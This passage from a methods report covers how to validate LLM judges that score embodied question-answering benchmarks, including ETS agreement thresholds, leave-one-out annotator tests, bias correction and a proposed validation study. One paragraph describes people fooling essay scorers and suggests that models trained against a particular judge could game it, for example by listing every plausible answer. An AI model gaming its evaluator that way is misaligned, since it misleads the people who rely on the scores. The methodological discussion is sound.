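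The main example is SummEval, a set of news summaries that many researchers use to test automatic judges. The original raters scored fluency, meaning the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies compared judges' scores with these ratings but gave the judges different definitions and scales, and had them score summaries one at a time or in pairs. One prompt described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. A high correlation under these conditions doesn't show what the people and the judge have in common.

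A better judge doesn't correct a flawed scoring criterion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of language-model agents working in teams. The judge looked for any statement that conflicted with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was counted as making a false claim. Three capable judges made the same error when scored in the same way. The error also biased the study's main comparison because it affected one condition more than the other. OpenEQA's rule for agents that decline to answer has a similarly uneven effect, adding 11 to 18 points to the GPT-4 agents' scores for recorded tours and at most about 2 to the LLaMA-2 agents'.

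*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests validity with small edits to a text. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning and change it when the meaning changes. Seven judges averaged 0.945 on keeping the verdict but only 0.319 on changing it. They largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. In a robot's answer, such an edit could turn "the keys are probably on the table" into "the keys are on the table".

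Some of this criticism is weaker for short factual answers. Whether "2 microwaves" means the same as "Two microwaves" is hardly a matter of opinion, unlike fluency or helpfulness. If the reference is right, a careful person's verdict on such an answer is very close to what we want to measure. *EnronQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about emails, makes this point in defence of its judge, which only has to decide whether two answers match. One author checked 200 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with four.

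A judge can also clearly improve on the automatic scorer it replaces. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a text-only judge to recheck answers that the official scorers of several image benchmarks had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of these rejected answers, depending on the model, and the models' scores rose by 7.5 to 10.8 points.

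The reply works for the scoring step, and best for questions like "Is the microwave door propped open?". It is weaker for object locations and for the explanations in CFG-Bench, where people can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. It doesn't address guessing, since a guessed "brown" matches the reference as well as an observed one. The judge in *EnronQA* was also given the original email along with the reference, which helped it decide whether extra details in an answer were true or invented. OpenEQA's judge has no such source, and a judge or human rater would have to watch the video to check those details.

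## What it takes to replace human raters

Testing companies have used computer programs to score essays since the late 1990s, and they set thresholds that a program must meet before they use it. Most studies of EQA judges have no such thresholds.

### Thresholds from essay scoring

The best-known criteria come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) of the Educational Testing Service. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* treats agreement with human scores as one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and versions of the test, and how they affect test takers. The guidelines are for programs that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so a program that scores alone should arguably meet a higher standard.

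*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a later ETS memo by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), gives the three thresholds that testing programmes usually take from this framework. Weighted kappa (with squared differences) or the correlation between program and human scores should be at least 0.70, at which point the program accounts for about half the variance. Kappa between the program and a human should be less than 0.10 below kappa between two humans. The average program and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

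We can apply these thresholds to two of the judges described earlier, because weighted and ordinary kappa are the same for right-or-wrong marks.

| | Threshold | Gemini 2.5 Flash in SPATIALAB | GPT-5 in EmbodiSafety, single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa with people | At least 0.70 | 0.738 | 0.873 |
| Loss compared with agreement between people | Less than 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| Difference in average score (standard deviations) | Less than 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

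Each judge narrowly fails one test. Gemini fails because it is too strict, and GPT-5 fails because the experts rarely disagree with one another. With samples of 100 and 300 answers, either failure could be due to chance.

The averages published in MFE-ETP are enough to apply only the last test to GPT-3.5. If every answer was marked either "right" or "wrong", GPT-3.5 passes easily overall, with a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations. It fails in three of the eight categories, with differences of 0.26 on spatial questions, 0.20 on temporal questions and 0.19 on operations.

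A program can also be a better substitute for a human rater than another person. A memo by Casabianca and colleagues describes a test item that asked schoolchildren learning English to describe a picture. Two people's scores for the same description correlated at 0.823. The memo also reports how well a program predicts the average score that many raters would give, on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every description the overall average and 1 is perfect. ETS's c-rater scored 0.986, while one human rater would score only about 0.79. But c-rater was trained on human scores for that item, while most EQA judges get only a short prompt.

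These figures describe ordinary test takers, who weren't trying to fool the program. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues told writing experts how ETS's essay scorer worked and invited them to write essays it would score wrongly. The experts were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, later worked with students on a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and commercial scorers gave the results high marks. A human rater would have caught both tricks, but neither appears in a sample of ordinary essays. EQA judges could have the same problem if developers train models to score well with a particular judge, since a model might learn to name every plausible location for the keys.

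### Leaving one person out

A fixed threshold such as 0.70 is hard to justify for every task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the judge with the people it would replace. At least three people and the judge score the same answers, and then:

1. Leave out one person and use the remaining people's marks as the standard.
2. For each answer, measure how close the judge and the left-out person are to that standard. For marks on a scale, this is the root-mean-square difference from the remaining people's marks.
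3. Calculate ρ(judge), the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and ρ(person), the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If it is, the judge beats that person.
5. Repeat this for every person, adjusting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

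Suppose two people score the answer "microwave" 3 and 4. If the left-out person gives it a 3 and the judge gives it a 4, they tie because their scores are equally close to those of the other two people. If the judge gives it a 5 instead, its score is further away and it loses to the left-out person on that answer.

Suppose that, over 100 answers, the judge is closer on 10, the person is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Then ρ(judge) is 0.85 and ρ(person) is 0.90. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. If ε is 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2)/0.05 = −3, the p-value is about 0.002, and the judge wins. If ε is 0.1, the statistic is −1, the p-value is about 0.16, and the judge doesn't win. A judge can therefore "beat" a person while doing somewhat worse, and how much worse depends on ε.

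Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. This gives a judge the most leeway on tasks that need experts, where mistakes often matter most. The choice of ε can also determine whether a judge passes. In an analysis of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

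With their recommended values, Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. Adding four scored examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth, the SummEval news summaries. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested could replace people in judging colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

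A judge can pass without being very discerning. People who rated SummEval's summaries for consistency with the original articles gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed on this criterion largely because it also gave mostly top marks, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time. Yet Mistral's correlation with human scores across all of SummEval's criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare marks more weight in such cases. EQA studies may need to do this as models improve and most answers deserve a 5.

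### The task matters more than the judge

The procedure needs the same people to score many of the same answers, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the answers, draws three human marks for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's mark, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if alpha for three people is 0.80, disagreement is 0.20, so alpha with the judge must stay above 0.78. The judge passes only if at least 95% of the resamples each meet their own limit.

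Gemini's results in SPATIALAB would almost certainly fail this test. Fleiss' kappa, which is close to alpha here, was 0.774 for the three human raters, so the limit is about 0.751. Gemini's average kappa with them was 0.738. Replacing one person with Gemini changes two of the three pairs, so the panel average becomes (0.774 + 2 × 0.738)/3 = 0.750, which is almost exactly at the limit and leaves no room for sampling error.

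Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35%). When they chose the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, 95 passed (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. No model passed on Flickr8k-Expert, in which experts rate descriptions of photographs. Replacing one expert with Gemini 3.7 Flash reduced alpha only from 0.87 to 0.85, but that was below the limit of about 0.857. A judge has little room for error when people agree this well, as they probably do on many short EQA answers.

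The CIFAR-10H dataset has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test's results were right. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. A model that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100. But on datasets without known labels, the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people. Its results also mean little when people hardly agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

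An earlier study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), also found large differences between tasks. It tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. GPT-4o had the highest average agreement with the human ratings, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 on categories and its Spearman correlation was 0.50 on graded scales. On individual datasets, its kappa ranged from 0.84 for whether an answer followed ordinary instructions to −0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations. Poor agreement among humans doesn't explain all the low values. On one categorical dialogue task, GPT-4o's kappa with the combined human ratings was 0.05, while a single person's was 0.58. On generated recipes, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.78, higher than a single person's 0.65.

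On graded scales, every model in JUDGE-BENCH also agreed better with non-experts than with experts, so a judge may look better in a study that uses crowd workers than in one that uses specialists. The models also agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text, and EQA judges mostly score machine-written text. The models in JUDGE-BENCH are old now, but the results from Omar and colleagues suggest that newer judges still need a separate check for each task.

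### When raters have good reason to disagree

Leave-one-out tests use the other raters' marks as the standard, which works well if most disagreement is careless error. But when the reference answer is "Two microwaves", careful raters may think that a 3 and a 4 are both reasonable marks for the answer "microwave". If they have to choose one, their marks won't show that they found both reasonable.

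Suppose that 40% of raters would only accept an answer, 20% would only reject it, and 40% think either verdict is reasonable. If everyone in the last group chooses to reject it, the majority verdict is a rejection, by 60% to 40%. A judge that accepts the answer then counts as wrong, although 80% of the raters consider its verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. They compared five commercial models on rating toxic comments. Using the usual methods, they selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable ratings. They recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

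Disagreement among raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond correlation* that an overall correlation can hide a judge's errors, and recommend separating items on which people agree from those on which they don't. When many items are uncertain, people correlate poorly with each other, so a judge can easily correlate with them just as well. On items where people are consistent, the same judge may fall well short of human agreement. For EQA, a developer should therefore look separately at answers that every rater gave a 5 or every rater gave a 1. A wrong score on one of those answers is a clear mistake, while a 4 for "microwave" may not be.

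### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful if people score a sample of the answers and researchers use it to correct the judge's total. The earlier equation for the observed score, p × s + (1 − p) × f, is the same as f + p × (s − f). Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the model's corrected score:

p = (observed − f)/(s − f),

where s and f are again the shares of its correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts.

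Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example, the judge gives model A 55% and model B 50.9%, although B is more accurate. The correction puts B ahead. For A, s is 0.95 and f is 0.15, so p = (0.55 − 0.15)/0.80 = 50%. For B, s is 0.90 and f is 0.05, so p = (0.509 − 0.05)/0.85 = 54%.

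The correction works only because it uses separate values of s and f for each model. If we save money by applying the average values (s = 0.925 and f = 0.10) to both models, A's corrected score is 54.5% and B's is 49.6%. A's false lead grows from 4.1 points to 5.0, because dividing by s − f enlarges any remaining bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same s and f put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate values for each model put it 0.2 points behind, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The judge marked Gemma's correct answers as correct only slightly more often than its wrong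 ones (s − f was 0.09), so the correction divided by a number close to zero.

Even with a good judge, a small human sample leaves considerable uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

[observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human sample. Suppose the judge scores all 1,636 of A's answers on OpenEQA, and people check 100 wrong and 100 correct ones. The 95% interval is then about 50% ± 6 points. If people scored 200 random answers and researchers ignored the judge, it would be about ±7 points.

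### How much human work a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually makes better use of the human sample. It starts with the average human mark on the sample and adjusts it for how the sample differs from the whole benchmark:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample).

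Suppose people accept 48% of A's sampled answers, while the judge accepts 54% of the sample and 55% of all the answers. The sample seems to be slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 48 + 0.8 × (55 − 54) = 48.8%. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average. The method therefore avoids dividing by a number close to zero. In Fiedler's biology example, a version of this method correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still did not include the true lead of 4.8.

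The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks on individual answers. Even if the judge scores unlimited answers for free, its marks explain only a share r² of the variance in human marks. The rest has to come from the human sample, so with the best λ,

variance of the estimate = (1 − r²) × (variance of human marks)/(size of the human sample).

With a judge, each human mark is therefore worth at most 1/(1 − r²) marks without one. For model A, r is 0.80, so the limit is 2.8. The gain is below that limit because OpenEQA has only 1,636 questions. With the judge, 200 human marks give the same precision as about 460 without it, and the interval is about ±4.6 points.

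If we use OpenEQA's Spearman correlations as rough estimates of r, the limit is 4.4 for GPT-4 (correlation 0.88) and 1.6 for GPT-3.5 (correlation 0.61). Using MFE-ETP's correlation of 0.95 would wrongly suggest a tenfold saving, because that figure is for category averages.

The saving also shrinks as models improve. With the same s of 0.95 and f of 0.15, the limit falls from 2.8 for a model that is right half the time to 2.0 at 90% accuracy and 1.6 at 95%. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024). If the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels. A reference answer helps an EQA judge stay more accurate than the model, because the judge doesn't have to work out the answer itself, but this becomes harder as models improve.

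None of these corrections can fix a wrong reference that the human raters followed.

### A validation study for embodied question answering

A study that could justify using a judge on a benchmark like OpenEQA might look like this.

A validation study could take 40 questions at random from each of OpenEQA's seven categories and collect answers from five models, for a total of 280 questions and 1,400 answers. The models should have similar scores and be ones people want to compare. At least one should come from the judge's developer, and at least one should write long answers. Blind guesses and human answers can go in a separate sample so that they don't inflate the ICC.

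Four people score every answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what score the judge gave. They first score how well the answer matches the reference, using the judge's instructions. Then they watch the video and score whether the answer is correct, noting any other score they consider reasonable. This second score can reveal wrong or incomplete references, and skipping it would limit the conclusions the study can support. *OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.877 between human scores and those of a judge that could see scientific figures. The human raters hadn't seen the figures, however, and the paper acknowledges that the result doesn't validate how the judge reads them.

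The main statistic should be ICC(A,1), the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement. With each of the four people left out in turn, it is calculated between the judge and the average of the other three, and between the left-out person and the same average. The judge's mean ICC is then compared with the people's mean ICC. ICC(C,1) should also be reported to show how much of any difference comes from strictness. The 95% intervals should come from resampling whole questions, because the five answers to a question share a reference and may share its errors.

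**Sample size.** For two raters of similar strictness, the number of answers needed to estimate an ICC to within ±h is approximately

n = 1 + [1.96 × (1 − ICC²)/h]².

If we expect an ICC of 0.80 and want an interval of ±0.05, we need 1 + (1.96 × 0.36/0.05)² ≈ 200 answers. The design has 200 answers in each category, so it could give a useful result for spatial questions alone. If errors on the same question correlate at 0.1, those 200 answers give the same precision as about 143 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±0.06. For all 1,400 answers, the interval would be about ±0.02 before adjusting for this correlation.

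Each round of marking takes 5,600 human marks, fewer than the 6,544 that four people would give if they each scored one system on all of OpenEQA.

The study should also report the judge's average score minus the human average for each model, to show whether the judge is stricter with some models than others. Suppose the judge's credit for a single answer typically differs from the human credit by 0.2, slightly less than one mark on the five-point scale. With 280 answers, the 95% interval for a model's average difference is ±1.96 × 0.2/√280, or about ±2.3 percentage points. The interval for the gap between two models' differences is about ±3.3 points. The study could therefore detect a five-point bias towards one model, but probably not a two-point bias.

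The team should set the criteria for passing before anyone scores the answers. A reasonable rule, adapted from ETS, is that the judge's ICC must be less than 0.10 below the left-out person's, and the whole interval for the difference must fall within that limit. ETS's limit of 0.15 standard deviations for average scores is too loose for comparing models, because it allows a difference of 7.5 points when a model is right half the time. A limit of three points for each model would be better, and leads of three points or less should count as undecided. If the team tries several judges or prompts, it should choose among them using a separate set of answers, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate the final result.

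The team should publish every individual mark along with the judge's exact version and prompt. When a developer retires the judge, anyone can run its replacement on the same 1,400 answers without new human scoring. People would still have to mark a fresh sample when a new model is scored, since the judge may be stricter with that model's answers than with those of the original five.
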